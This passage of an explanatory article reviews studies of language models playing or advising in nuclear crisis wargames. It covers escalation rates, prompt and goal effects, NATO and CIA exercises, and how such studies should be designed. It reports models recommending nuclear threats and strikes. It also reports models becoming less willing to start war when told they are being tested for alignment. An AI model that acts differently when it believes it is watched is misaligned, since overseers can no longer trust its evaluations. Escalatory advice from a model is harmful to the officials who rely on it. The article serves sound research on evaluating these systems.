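The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. The language a model reasons in can also affect its answers. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave models the same nine rounds of an invented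 crisis and asked only for the tenth move. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

The answers often varied even when the prompt stayed the same. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and three officials separately ask it the same question, there is a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of them will get that advice. The officials may then mistake a difference between the answers they received for new information.

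A fixed set of answers can also hide what a model would otherwise recommend. Jensen and colleagues' arms-control questions originally offered only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The researchers have no expert answers to the same scenarios, so the benchmark compares models with one another, not with people.

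### Why do the models escalate?

Panda and Reddie blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Jervis's, are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or stop a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they voice their doubts only in private. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies of escalation, told Politico that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", the general who complained about the Sigma games. The Decoder reports that her team also suspects the training data, though she says nobody really knows the cause.

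League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game instead. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. Their game was about a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. At first the models set their own aims and wrote their own moves. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

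They admit that they ran each version too few times to decide between the explanations. But Payne's transcripts contain some support for their explanation. In one game, Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing its role as aggressor and the scenario's statement that "this opportunity may not come again". A human player given the same instructions might also have taken them as an order to press on.

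The models' own tendencies must matter too. In one of Payne's scenarios, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. In tests by Brennan and colleagues, a small model called Mistral 7B often drifted towards negotiation, even when that did not suit the character it was playing.

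League and Dawson propose an experiment with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. It would vary whether the model receives a goal and whether it picks moves from a menu, which gives four versions of the game. The explanations predict different results:

| Version | If goals cause escalation | If menus cause it | If the model escalates regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal, free text | Low | Low | High |
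| No goal, menu | Low | High | High |
| Goal, free text | High | Low | High |
| Goal, menu | High | High | High |

League and Dawson's runs suggest low escalation in the first row and high escalation in the third, which favours goals as the explanation. Payne's tournament belongs roughly in the last row, where every explanation predicts the same result. The second row would be the most useful to fill next, because it would show whether a menu of violent options is enough by itself to cause escalation. By the formula used earlier for experimental wargames, about 90 runs of each version would reliably detect a difference between rates of 50 and 70 per cent. That is 360 runs for all four versions, in line with the few hundred that League and Dawson think they need.

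Even if the experiment clearly showed that goals affect escalation, the training text could still be a cause, because it may teach a model to pursue its goals through threats. To test that, researchers could take two copies of an open-weight model and train one further on accounts of crises that ended in compromise, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If only the first then escalated less in the same game, the training text would be part of the cause. Human teams should play the four versions too. If people also resort to nuclear weapons when told to settle the dispute on their own terms, the problem lies more in the instruction than in the model.

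### People against a model

George Mason University's National Security Institute first gave the same Taiwan crisis to a committee of people and to one simulated by GPT-4 (Jaffer and Jones, 2024, *Artificial Instinct*). In November 2025 it put people and a model on opposite sides, in a game described in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026). Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the players had five turns to deal with it.

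The model was a demanding opponent. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The allies split between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. Organisers who mainly want to put pressure on an alliance could find such an opponent very useful, even if Moscow would have acted differently.

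The model was less convincing as a portrayal of Russia. Experts on Russia found it too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, approached another leader privately or reacted out of all proportion. Some participants also thought it would have kept up the pressure whatever NATO did.

Wolfe traces much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not Vladimir Putin's temperament. Under that prompt, Russia never threatened nuclear war. In Payne's games, where the rules rewarded escalation, the models used nuclear weapons almost every time. The models and scenarios also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits League and Dawson's suspicion that the set-up accounts for much of the outcome.

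Wolfe recommends giving the model a profile of the leader, with triggers for taking sudden risks. That would probably make it feel more Russian, but the organisers would then be choosing how often Russia behaves recklessly. The attachés and experts could only judge whether its behaviour looked plausible, and experts have a poor record of predicting what adversaries will do. A better test would be to give the model real crises that occurred after its training ended and compare its moves with what the government did.

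### People advised by a model

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, have studied models as advisers. Their system, Snow Globe, can play a wargame, adjudicate it and write injects. In April 2025 six people used it to develop a response to a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant. They chose from six assistant characters, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive course and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive one.

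Brennan and colleagues report that players consulted their assistants often and were generally receptive to the advice. Three-quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. If that result holds, it partly meets Schelling's requirement that a game produce ideas a person would not have had alone. But the figure probably means three of the four people who answered the survey, since three-quarters of six players is not a whole number.

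All the respondents agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", which measures trust more than accuracy. Only one player, who had much more experience writing prompts, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Deferring to a fluent assistant could distort a discussion much as deferring to a senior officer does, and the deference would be harder to notice if each player consulted the assistant privately.

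Because the players chose their own assistants, the organisers could not tell from the game whether the assistants changed the players' decisions. A player who picked the Aggressor may already have wanted a forceful response. To test the assistants' effect, organisers would have to assign them to teams at random and leave some teams without one.

### When the model is the thing to study

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat a game between models as a wargame, because wargames exist to study human judgement. League and Dawson would widen the definition to include any decision-maker, since they expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together. Both pairs still accept that games between models reveal how those models behave.

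That matters if officials consult the models. The US Defense Department has moved from studying generative AI to piloting it, according to *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of models' military planning. The Jerusalem Post reports that a platform called GenAI.mil brings Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT into military work. An official who would never let a model launch a weapon might still ask it for options, and a model that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such a threat seem routine.

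A study of this kind has to test the system that officials will use. Jensen and colleagues note that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested. More runs cannot correct for using the wrong model or a biased one. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong weight.

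Researchers also have to keep the test itself from changing how models behave. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, in 32 situations. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. The models mainly gave less weight to the chance of winning and to public support, and did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. Few organisers would write such a blunt sentence, but a prompt that opens by announcing a wargame may also make models more or less willing to start a war.

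Familiar history can also distort the results. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events. The model seemed to be repeating the historical record, which would make it a poor guide to an unprecedented crisis. League and Dawson suggest starting from a historical case and changing it a little at a time to find when the model stops repeating what happened.

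Testing a model alone still doesn't show how its advice affects the officials who read it. RAND could give some Robot Insurgency groups an assistant that favours force, give others one that favours restraint, and give the rest no assistant. Participants would write down their recommendations before and after consulting the assistant. The results would show how much the advice changed their recommendations and whether they noticed which kind of assistant they had.
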